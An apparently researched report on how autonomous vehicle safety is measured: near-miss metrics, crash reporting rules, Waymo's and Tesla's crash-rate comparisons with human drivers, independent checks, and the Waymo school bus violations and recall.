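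An analyst could use this calculation to sort thousands of events automatically, but only roughly. If the vehicle 60 metres ahead had just begun an emergency stop, the closing speed would be about to rise sharply, and the "overreaction" would be good driving. The calculation also works better for a car ahead in the same lane than for a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

Much of the evidence linking near misses to crashes comes from human drivers. In the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, researchers at Virginia Tech fitted 100 cars with cameras and sensors and followed them for about a year. Over roughly 2 million miles they recorded 69 crashes with complete data, 761 near crashes and 8,295 milder incidents. That is 11 near crashes for every crash, and one near crash every 2,600 miles. Feng Guo and colleagues analysed the data in 2010 and found a strong relationship between the frequencies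 of crashes and near crashes. They also found that estimates based on near crashes tended to understate how much a factor such as distraction raises the risk of a crash.

This supports counting near misses, with two reservations. Most of the crashes were minor, so the study provides little evidence about deaths. The ratio of 11 to 1 also comes from human drivers, whose near crashes often begin with a glance away from the road. An automated car doesn't get distracted, but it may brake for an object that isn't there, so its ratio will be different and may change with every software update.

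Another approach estimates crash risk from the near misses themselves. The analyst takes the lowest time-to-collision in each conflict and fits a curve, called a generalized extreme value distribution, to the results. A crash is a conflict in which that time reaches zero, so the part of the curve beyond zero gives the probability of a crash, even if the data contain none. In the simplest version of the curve, if the most common lowest value is m seconds and the spread is s seconds, then:

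probability of a crash = 1 − exp(−exp(−m ÷ s))

With m at 1.5 seconds and s at 0.30, about 1 conflict in 150 ends in a crash. With s at 0.25, about 1 in 400 does, so reducing the spread by a twentieth of a second cuts the estimated risk by more than 60%. The method can give a warning years before crash statistics could, but its accuracy depends on the fit at the extreme end, where there are the fewest data.

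In *SAVeD*, Zhai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of curve to videos of cars with driver assistance. They searched more than 300,000 videos on sites such as YouTube and kept 2,119, which show 1,040 collisions, 602 near misses and 477 system errors that led to neither. Software estimated the distance to moving objects in each frame, which gave a time-to-collision without data from the manufacturer.

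The method is useful because outsiders can apply it, but the sample can't give a crash rate. People upload the dramatic moments, and nobody knows how many miles the cars drove without incident. Collisions outnumber near misses in the sample by almost two to one, whereas the 100-Car study found eleven near crashes for every crash.

### The Cruise braking investigation

Hard braking is also a hazard itself, because the driver behind may not stop in time. The California State Assembly cites a study of intersection crashes which found that 58% of the automated vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. This could be because automated cars brake in ways other drivers don't expect, but the figure doesn't prove it, since other drivers also run into automated cars that are stopped at red lights.

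NHTSA opened an investigation after complaints that Cruise's cars braked hard for no good reason, and after several rear-end collisions. It closed the investigation in August 2024, after Cruise recalled its software to correct the miscalculations that caused the braking. The following driver usually gets the blame for a rear-end collision, so each crash alone could have looked like that driver's mistake, but the repeated braking pointed to a fault in Cruise's cars.

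The regulator learned of this fault through complaints and crashes, although each car had recorded its own braking. A routine count of those records might have revealed it sooner. California's present rule would have covered only some of the braking. Cruise would have had to report hard braking by its test cars on roads with limits of 35 mph or more, but not on slower streets or during paid rides.

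### False alarms and misses

Under California's rule, a stop for a child in the road counts the same as a stop for a shadow if the speeds match. The California DMV changed the threshold during the rulemaking because over-reporting "benign safety maneuvers" could have misled the public about how safe the cars were. A stricter threshold leaves fewer justified stops in the data, but it can't remove them all, because the most justified stops often involve the hardest braking.

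Airlines deal with this by having analysts check events and, where necessary, call the crew. California's form instead records the type of object the car braked for. A high share of stops for "no recognized object" would suggest that a car is braking at nothing. But the entry comes from the system whose judgement is in question. If the software mistakes a plastic bag for a pedestrian, the report will list a vulnerable road user, and the stop will look justified. Only the video would show the mistake, and companies don't have to submit video with the braking form.

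The opposite error, in which a car fails to see a hazard and doesn't brake for it, is more dangerous, but a confident mistake like this doesn't appear in the braking data. Avride's car in Dallas was moving at 7 miles per hour when it changed lanes into a truck. Even braking to a full stop from that speed is a change of only 3.1 m/s, barely enough to count as a hard-braking event. When an automated car cuts in front of someone who brakes in time, the hard braking happens in the other vehicle.

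Zhai and colleagues collected 477 examples of this kind of silent error, in which the system made a mistake and the driver took over before the car came close to a collision. They also mention systems that misidentify school buses or misread speed limit signs. A car that misreads a 25 mph sign as 45 may still drive smoothly. Their examples involved Level 2 cars, which California's braking rule doesn't cover, but an ADS could make similar mistakes.

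Police notices can record some violations that braking-triggered records miss. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice when they see an automated vehicle break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. A car that runs a red light without braking could therefore be recorded if an officer saw it.

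A single measure also gives companies a bad incentive if a regulator or the public judges them by it. The easiest way to reduce hard braking is to make the car slower to react, so that it no longer brakes for shadows but sometimes also fails to brake for pedestrians. Tracking close approaches as well would help reveal this, because such a car will pass closer to people and reach lower times-to-collision even as it brakes hard less often. If hard braking and close approaches both fall, the driving has probably improved. California collects the distance and closing speed only for events that already involved hard braking, so its data can't show that trade-off.

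### What companies track themselves

Companies can count far more than they report. Such an internal measure is called a safety performance indicator in UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products. The indicator tests a specific claim in the company's safety case, the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

Suppose a company claims that its cars leave at least 1.5 metres when passing cyclists, except on one pass in 10,000. It can measure the gap on every pass. If the cars come closer than that on one pass in 2,000, the claim is false and the argument that depends on it must be revised, even though no cyclist has been hurt. Airlines do something similar with approach speeds, but they take the limit from a flight manual rather than from a claim of their own.

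Little of this monitoring is public. Waymo has released 4,021 video clips of rare driving situations, which Zhai and colleagues class as near misses, so the company can evidently find such moments in its recordings. But the clips don't show how often these situations occur, and outsiders can't tell what limits a company sets or what it does when its cars pass them.

California now requires every applicant for a testing permit to describe its safety case to the state's DMV, including how it manages risk while its vehicles are in use. The description must give examples of safety incidents the company detected and explain how it dealt with them. The DMV may ask outside experts to review the description. But the rule's definition of a safety case doesn't name any indicators or set any limits, so a company could comply by describing its procedures well, without giving any figures on how its cars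 drive.

### UN rules for vehicles in service

In Europe and many other places, a government body called a type approval authority must approve a vehicle model before it goes on sale. The UN regulations that these authorities apply have begun to cover vehicles already in use. Regulation 171, on Level 2 driver assistance, requires a manufacturer that becomes aware of any safety-critical occurrence to notify the authority "as soon as practical". This applies if the system was on at the time or had been on within the previous five seconds. The UN's newer regulation on ADS also requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-critical occurrences.

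The reporting duty in Regulation 171 is closer to the SGO than to flight data monitoring. It applies only when an occurrence is serious enough to be called critical and the manufacturer knows of it. A carmaker with poor telemetry will therefore have less to report, as in the United States.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) has asked NHTSA to replace its 30-second window with the five-second one in Regulation 171. At 65 miles per hour a car covers about 480 feet in five seconds and more than half a mile in 30, so the shorter window would exclude many crashes that had little to do with the automation. It would still include Pony.ai's crash, which came 2.5 seconds after the system shut down, but it could exclude a crash in which a confused driver believed for ten seconds that the car was still steering.

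In the same letter, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asks NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 crash reports, although Regulation 171 covers Level 2. It argues that early warning reports and owners' complaints would still keep the agency informed. It also objects to the labour of reviewing every crash carmakers hear about to find the reportable ones. From 2018 to 2022, carmakers passed about 18,000 claims and notices a year to NHTSA under the early warning rules alone. Much of the work is people reading ambiguous accounts of crashes. Having the car's own software check a threshold would require far less of this work, but only for cars that record the data and send them back.

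## Manufacturers' mileage data and comparisons with human drivers

A crash count becomes a rate when someone divides it by the miles driven. Up to June 2026, Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had about 183 crashes in which someone reported an injury:

183 ÷ 271.3 ≈ 0.67 crashes per million miles

Anyone can look up the crashes in the federal SGO file, but the mileage data come from Waymo, since NHTSA doesn't collect them and California's figures cover only one state. *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), reports that other companies with Level 4 vehicles publish little or no mileage. Most of what outsiders know about how robotaxis compare with human drivers is therefore about Waymo.

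The company with the best data for a comparison also has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues therefore ask for open methods and independent replication, but they don't treat this interest as a reason to reject operators' studies, since only the operators could have done some of them.

A fleet's crash rate means little without a human benchmark, which is an estimate of the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Most disputes about studies that compare the two concern how to construct the benchmark.

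### Waymo's results to June 2026

Waymo publishes its comparison with human drivers on a web page, the Safety Impact hub, along with downloadable crash lists, mileage data and benchmarks. The hub covers miles driven with no human driver in the car: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

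| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Air bag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% | 92–98% |

The intervals in the last column are based on the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply. They were calculated with the Poisson exact method, a standard way to allow for chance in counts of rare events, and assume no uncertainty in the human benchmark. Waymo's own intervals for the reductions use a slightly different method. Neither set accounts for the error that a badly chosen benchmark would introduce.

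Waymo's vehicles were in three serious-injury crashes, compared with about 58 predicted from the benchmark, a reduction of 95%. Waymo counts a crash in this group only if a police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, and it marks the crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Two more crashes would lower the reduction to 91%, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but a few missing reports couldn't reverse the result.

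Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash. The benchmark predicts 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For crashes with pedestrians the figures are 93 and 7, and for cyclists 65 and 9. The difference is much smaller for rear-end collisions, at 169 and 88, where a robotaxi can avoid hitting the car ahead but has less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

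Kusano and six colleagues at Waymo (2023) compared the company's first 7.14 million driverless miles with human driving. They found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 80%. The reduction for all police-reported crashes was 55%. A second paper, in 2025, extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and 11 crash types. The largest reduction was at intersections. Waymo (2026) reports that the reduction in serious-injury crashes was 92% in its 170-million-mile update and 94% after more than 220 million miles.

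Mileage has grown 38-fold since the first paper while the injury result has barely changed, so chance in the early data can't explain the result. But Waymo's researchers wrote all of these studies and used closely related methods, so an error in the benchmark could have carried over from one study to the next.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where it has driven too few miles for a comparison.

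A comparison of robotaxis with human drivers first has to count the same thing for both. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed cars and its own miles, so the matching human figure is 3.3. A fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would look about 75% worse than them if it were compared with the 1.9 figure.

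The crashes also have to be of similar severity. In 41% of the Waymo collisions in the SGO data (excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Few human drivers would report such a bump. Waymo therefore concentrates on injuries and air bag deployments, which both federal and police records capture fairly well. Waymo's release notes (2025) show that the hub switched its focus to the most severe outcomes in June of that year. Comparisons for minor collisions can still be downloaded.

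Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data also leave out untouched vehicles. This keeps the comparison with human drivers fair, but it omits crashes that a robotaxi causes without contact.

Waymo then adjusts for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police don't hear of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the hub's benchmark of 3.77 would be about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that the 32% is a national estimate, that the share may differ by city, and that it can't easily put a confidence interval on the figure. It doesn't correct the air bag or serious-injury benchmarks, so those comparisons, if anything, understate its advantage.

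The last adjustment is for location. Waymo divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each by the share of Waymo's miles driven there:

benchmark = sum of (share of Waymo's miles in each area × human crash rate in that area)

Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the right benchmark is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. A fleet with 2.4 crashes per million miles has a crash rate 14% below the citywide human average, but 50% below that of humans with the same mix of downtown and suburban driving.

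The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day. Because crash rates are higher late at night, a fleet that drove mostly at night would be compared with a benchmark that was too low.

### Insurance claims

Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, have compared third-party liability claims instead of crashes. These are claims that other people make against the driver or operator for damage or injury. They come closer to measuring responsibility than crash counts do, since someone whose car hits a stationary robotaxi is less likely to claim against Waymo.

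The first study covered 3.8 million miles, with no injury claims. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), a separate review of the evidence, reports the study's result as 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, against 3.26 for private cars insured in the same zip codes. The review also raises a problem with the benchmark, since insurers know how many claims their customers face but only estimate how far those customers drive. If customers drove 20% less than estimated, their true claim rate would be 25% higher.

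The second study covered 25.3 million miles. Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re* reports nine property damage claims and two injury claims. Waymo's claim rates were 88% lower for property damage and 92% lower for injuries than a human baseline drawn from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of driving. Because there were so few Waymo claims, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from roughly 77% to 95% for the property damage reduction and 71% to 99% for the injury reduction.

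This study also addressed the objection that robotaxis are newer than the average car on the road. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes in its review of the claims studies that the reductions were 86% and 90% against only the latest generation of human-driven vehicles, many of which have modern driver assistance. These newer cars had fewer claims than the average car, but the difference was small compared with Waymo's.

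### Independent checks

The IIHS study is the most useful check on Waymo's method because it handles unreported crashes differently. Teoh and colleagues began with 977 separate SGO incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed those that were off public roads, weren't crashes, or happened while a human was driving. They read the remaining 736 narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about the same crash in an ordinary car, without expensive sensors or a company name on the side. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

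Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles on similar types of road. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

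IIHS found that injury crashes were 81% less frequent for robotaxis than for human drivers, almost the same reduction as in Waymo's studies. The two methods give very different human injury crash rates, 1.49 per million miles for IIHS and 3.77 for Waymo. Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human count, whereas IIHS removes the equivalent crashes from the robotaxi count. The similar reductions are what we should expect if both corrections are sound.

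The agreement is weaker within a single city. In San Francisco, for example, the result can change a lot depending on how a crash is defined and which roads are chosen.

| Injury crashes in San Francisco, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's hub | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% lower |
| Waymo's crash rate against the IIHS human rate | 0.67 | 1.27 | 47% lower |

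The hub's human rate is 5.3 times the IIHS rate. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining factor of 3.6 probably comes from geography. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its figure towards the San Francisco streets its cars use most. The two rates also cover different periods and use different mileage sources. IIHS notes that the official mileage estimate for the area changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of an error.

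The 47% in the last row is an unfair comparison because it counts every injury alleged in a Waymo crash but only those human crashes that were reported to the police. An analyst could produce a figure like this by downloading two public files and dividing. Waymo still does better in all three rows, which is stronger evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

The IIHS method relies on subjective judgements, and many of the narratives are partly redacted or give little detail. IIHS counted every "maybe" as reportable, which biases the comparison against Waymo. Some results are too uncertain to use. Waymo's cars were struck from behind 40% less often than human drivers' cars, but the interval for the ratio runs from 0.35 to 1.03, which includes 1, or no difference. The ratio for cyclists was 1.19, based on only three crashes.

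Empty cars complicate the injury figures in all of these studies. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. Waymo responds that air bags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that air bag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good argument that empty cars don't explain most of the reduction in injuries, although they must explain some of it.

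*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. It compares 828 ADS crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those in the Crash Report Sampling System, NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' crash narratives into the federal crash types, and accepted a difference only if it held under several definitions of a reportable crash.

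The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. In rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit the other vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, with a confidence interval of 5 to 23. Across all human drivers, the two counts are equal.

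These results agree with Waymo's. Waymo reports its biggest reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes, and when one type of crash falls by more than the total, its share of all crashes shrinks. Jang's data can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall. The comparison is also not quite a test of the whole industry, because Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes in it. Without Waymo, the rear-end result is in the same direction, but the interval widens to between 0 and 45.

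Jang also found that tows can be a misleading sign of severity in the federal data. The SGO records 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, against 159 in which the other vehicle did, because operators retrieve cars that can't continue by themselves even when the damage is slight. If every tow is treated as a sign of severity, driverless cars appear to have ten times the expected share of serious reversing crashes. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained.

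The language model also introduced errors. It chose the right crash type in 74% of the cases Jang could check, and it tended to follow the company's account of who hit whom. It identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the coded contact points showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle. Jang therefore used those contact points for the rear-end result.

### The RAVE checklist

Researchers tried to standardize such comparisons with the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist, published in 2025. Under the checklist, analysts should match crash outcomes and mileage between automated vehicles and human drivers, account for geography, road type, driving conditions and the system's ODD, and deal openly with differences in reporting. IIHS dealt with these differences by reading crash narratives, and Waymo did so by correcting the human crash rate.

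RAVE recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, which companies often publish, because differences in miles per crash are misleading. Suppose one system drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

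The checklist's 15 authors include several Waymo researchers and two of the three people who wrote the IIHS study. The checklist therefore draws on broad expertise, but the field's main independent study and its main company studies also share some assumptions about what makes a good comparison. Waymo assessed its own 2025 paper against the checklist and published the result in an appendix. The checklist is being developed into an international standard, which would make outside assessment easier to organise.

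### Tesla's statistics

Tesla's published figures mostly concern Level 2 driver assistance in private cars, so they measure the system and a supervising human together. If the driver prevents a crash, the system's safety record looks better.

In late 2025 Tesla separated Full Self-Driving (FSD) from its older Autopilot system in its safety data for the first time and explained which crashes it counts. According to Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*, Tesla counts a collision as major if it fires an air bag or another restraint that can't be reset. This definition leaves out many injuries to pedestrians and cyclists. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact.

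By February 2026, FSD had covered 8.2 billion miles and averaged 5.3 million miles per major collision, according to *Tesla's FSD Logs 8.2B Miles with 7x Fewer Collisions*, a summary on an investor site. Tesla advertised this as seven times fewer major collisions. The result depends heavily on which group Tesla chooses for comparison, and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the figures for the other groups.

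| Comparison group | Miles per major collision | FSD's miles per collision, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| All US drivers | 660,000 | 8.0 |
| Teslas driven manually without active safety features | 855,000 | 6.2 |
| Teslas driven manually with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 |

Most of the gap between FSD and the average American driver also appears when people drive a modern Tesla themselves with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, made this one of his objections when the new format appeared. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, he noted that the average car in Tesla's US comparison is more than 12 years old. He concluded that none of the headline claims withstood scrutiny and called Tesla's document "marketing puffery".

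The mix of roads also affects the comparison. Only a little over 3 billion of the 8.2 billion FSD miles were in cities, and highways have fewer crashes per mile. Villpress quotes lower figures from the late 2025 release, with 2.9 million miles per major crash for FSD and 505,000 for the average driver. These figures probably exclude highway driving, because their ratio of 5.7 fits Tesla's separate claim of five times fewer collisions off the highway. If so, both FSD and human drivers crash considerably more often per mile when highways are excluded.

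Tesla answers some of this on its methodology page. It says it deliberately kept filtering to a minimum, and that differences in reporting criteria, unreported crashes and the makeup of the fleet could push the US average either way. It argues the difference is large enough to stand despite these limits. But changing the comparison group alone reduces the multiple from 8.0 to 2.4, so the limits aren't minor. Even 2.4 may be too high or too low, because drivers choose when to switch FSD on. If they take over in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, the hardest miles count as manual driving.

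Tesla changed its evidence again in 2026, as it sought approval in Europe. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, named after the European rule that allows exemptions for new technology, compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features. In one study on the dashboard, the rate of minor collisions during highway lane changes was 99% lower with FSD. According to EVwire, the dashboard draws on data from about 70,000 customers in five European countries, 1.9 billion miles driven in North America in 2025, and Tesla's engineering cars in Europe.

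Thai (2026) reports that Tesla claims 5.2 times fewer collisions than manual driving over 65 million kilometres in the five countries. This comparison is better than one with the US average because it holds the brand and safety equipment roughly constant. Tesla also says that emergency braking, harsh acceleration and hard swerving became much rarer. These events are similar to the exceedances that airlines monitor. But if a carmaker publishes only the comparison, outsiders cannot repeat it on matched roads.

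In a letter, Senator Markey's office questions Tesla's claim of "85% less crashes," which is based on a revised method. The letter cites a May 2026 Reuters investigation into why people who train Tesla's AI distrust the system and its safety statistics. Late and redacted crash reports also make it harder for outsiders to check Tesla's counts.

Critics can make the same kind of mistake. Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles driven by Tesla's Austin robotaxis by their 14 reported crashes, giving one per 57,000 miles. Tesla's own figure for the average driver is one minor collision per 229,000 miles, which would make the robotaxis four times worse. But SGO reports include light contacts that wouldn't appear in the human figure. If only 22% of the 14 were serious enough to report to the police, as in the IIHS sample, about three would remain, or one per 260,000 miles. Fourteen crashes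 and an estimated mileage are therefore not enough to support "four times worse". The adjusted rate doesn't show that the robotaxis match human drivers either, because the 22% comes from other fleets and older reporting rules.

### Pooling data through PARTS

Private cars with driver assistance come from many manufacturers, and no single company can see how a technology performs across all of them. NHTSA and a group of carmakers set up the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) in 2018 as a voluntary programme to fill this gap. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, holds the data.

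The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) is modelled on the FAA's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, which MITRE also supports. Airlines contribute flight data and voluntary safety reports, and MITRE removes identifying details and looks for hazards that no airline could detect alone. Carmakers in PARTS tell MITRE which safety features each car has. MITRE links the cars to police crash records from the states and publishes only combined results, so competitors don't see each other's data.

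The analysis gets around the lack of mileage data in much the same way as Jang's. For automatic emergency braking, it compares crashes in which the car hits the vehicle ahead with a control group of crashes in which the car is hit from behind, which the feature can't prevent. If the ratio of the first kind to the second is half as high for cars with the feature as for cars without it, the feature has probably halved the risk of hitting the vehicle ahead.

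The first PARTS study, in 2022, found that forward collision warning combined with automatic emergency braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49%. A larger study in 2025 found that the reduction grew from 46% in model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% in model years 2021 to 2023. Emergency braking for pedestrians reduced the crashes it is meant to prevent by only about 9%. No carmaker could have established these figures as convincingly with data from its own cars alone.

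PARTS still falls short of its aviation model. Its studies combine equipment lists with police reports, so they contain no near misses or routine driving data, and they usually can't show whether a feature was switched on. They don't assess robotaxis. They also publish only results pooled across companies, which encourages carmakers to take part but doesn't help buyers or regulators identify a poor system. Waymo cites this pooling as a precedent for combining all versions of its own software in one average. But PARTS evaluates whether a type of feature works, while people who share a street with Waymo's cars need to know about the version now on the road.

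### What a fleet average can show

With enough miles and a careful benchmark, a fleet study can establish an average crash rate in a known domain. The evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets they serve is now strong, because company data, insurance claims and IIHS's separate method all support that conclusion. This evidence does not cover Tesla, other robotaxis or places unlike those in the data. The cars in Waymo's dataset drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and none of the cities gets much snow (Quartz, 2026).

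The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Doing better than that average shows a benefit over current traffic, but a careful, sober driver is a harder standard. Waymo says that the hub doesn't establish whether its cars are safe enough. It decides that separately for each software release, through its safety case. It doesn't yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because they are too rare at its current mileage.

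Cumulative crash rates respond slowly to a new fault. Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week. If a faulty update doubled its injury crash rate for four weeks, the fleet would have about 21 injury crashes in that time instead of 11, but its cumulative rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles. The headline reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%. Weekly counts might reveal the increase, but it would be hard to notice in the public cumulative figures.

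A fault that appears only in one rare situation is even harder to find this way. If a car mishandles a situation it meets once in 100,000 miles, and one in 50 of those encounters injures someone, the fault adds 0.2 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's injury crash rate could include these crashes and still be far below the human benchmark, even if its cars made the same mistake 40 times a week.

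## Failures that outsiders found first

A fault that never causes a collision does not raise a fleet's crash rate, however often it occurs. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. A news report from Atlanta and video from buses in Austin, Texas, brought this to public attention.

### The school buses of Atlanta and Austin

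When an American school bus stops for children, its red lights flash and a stop sign swings out from its side on a stop arm. In Texas, other vehicles must stop and wait until the children are clear and the signals are off.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board came out of a side street in Atlanta, to the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and passed the extended stop arm on the other side. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus had blocked the driveway its car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children.

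NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident, which came from a media report, and none from the manufacturer. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) already had video of many violations by Waymo cars. Cameras on its school buses film vehicles that pass an extended stop arm, and the registered owner gets a violation notice by post. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the Atlanta case prompted the district to review its footage. Its bus drivers had not mentioned the Waymo cars. The review found 19 violations between the first day of school, 19 August, and 14 November. The notices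 for such violations go to Waymo, which owns the cars, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

On 5 November, Waymo wrote to Austin ISD, the school district, saying it had updated its software. The district's 20 November reply, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), reported an average of 1.5 violations a week and five since Waymo's letter. In one of the five, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo disagreed with the district's risk assessment and declined.

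The cars involved in the five later violations may still have had the old software, so these violations do not prove that the fix failed. Waymo installed the new version in stages between 5 and 17 November, and the last of the 19 violations happened on 14 November.

On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about the 19 incidents in the district's letter. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), she asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at those hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it, for 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It still refused to suspend service around schools and said its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

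### What Waymo's own monitoring had found

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was holding the bus up and drive on to clear the way. The fix gave priority to staying stopped for the bus.

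By this account, Waymo's monitoring had worked. It detected a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus on 22 September and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. (The Atlanta case happened on the same date, but Waymo doesn't say whether it is the same event, and NHTSA describes the Atlanta car as stopping.) In October, engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which Waymo's cars passed buses with the arm out. On 30 October, 38 days after the first known event, a safety committee ordered the fix without waiting for the next regular release. To see the rate rise, Waymo must have been counting these passes, much as an airline counts exceedances.

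The chronology gives only a month, October, for the engineers' analysis, so it doesn't establish whether Waymo began it before the Atlanta video became news or before NHTSA opened its investigation. It also can't explain everything on the Austin videos, which start in the first week of the school year, about a month before most of the fleet had the faulty release. Waymo links 12 citations to the fault, none earlier than 25 September, so by Waymo's own dates the August passes had some other cause.

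### After the fix

The violations continued in 2026. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

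The November fix would not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and a human assistant then gave it the wrong answer. An automatic check could also easily have missed the violation. If the check had used the assistant's answer as its record of whether the signals were on, it would have classed the pass as legal. The cameras on the bus did not depend on Waymo's software or staff.

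The district had documented 23 incidents by the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). The NTSB later added an incident from 25 March, as Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports. The NTSB has not yet announced a probable cause.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has solved the problem. NHTSA writes that "a majority" of the incidents it identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and will also look for the causes of the later incidents. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed. At least one later incident, the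 January case, involved a different kind of error.

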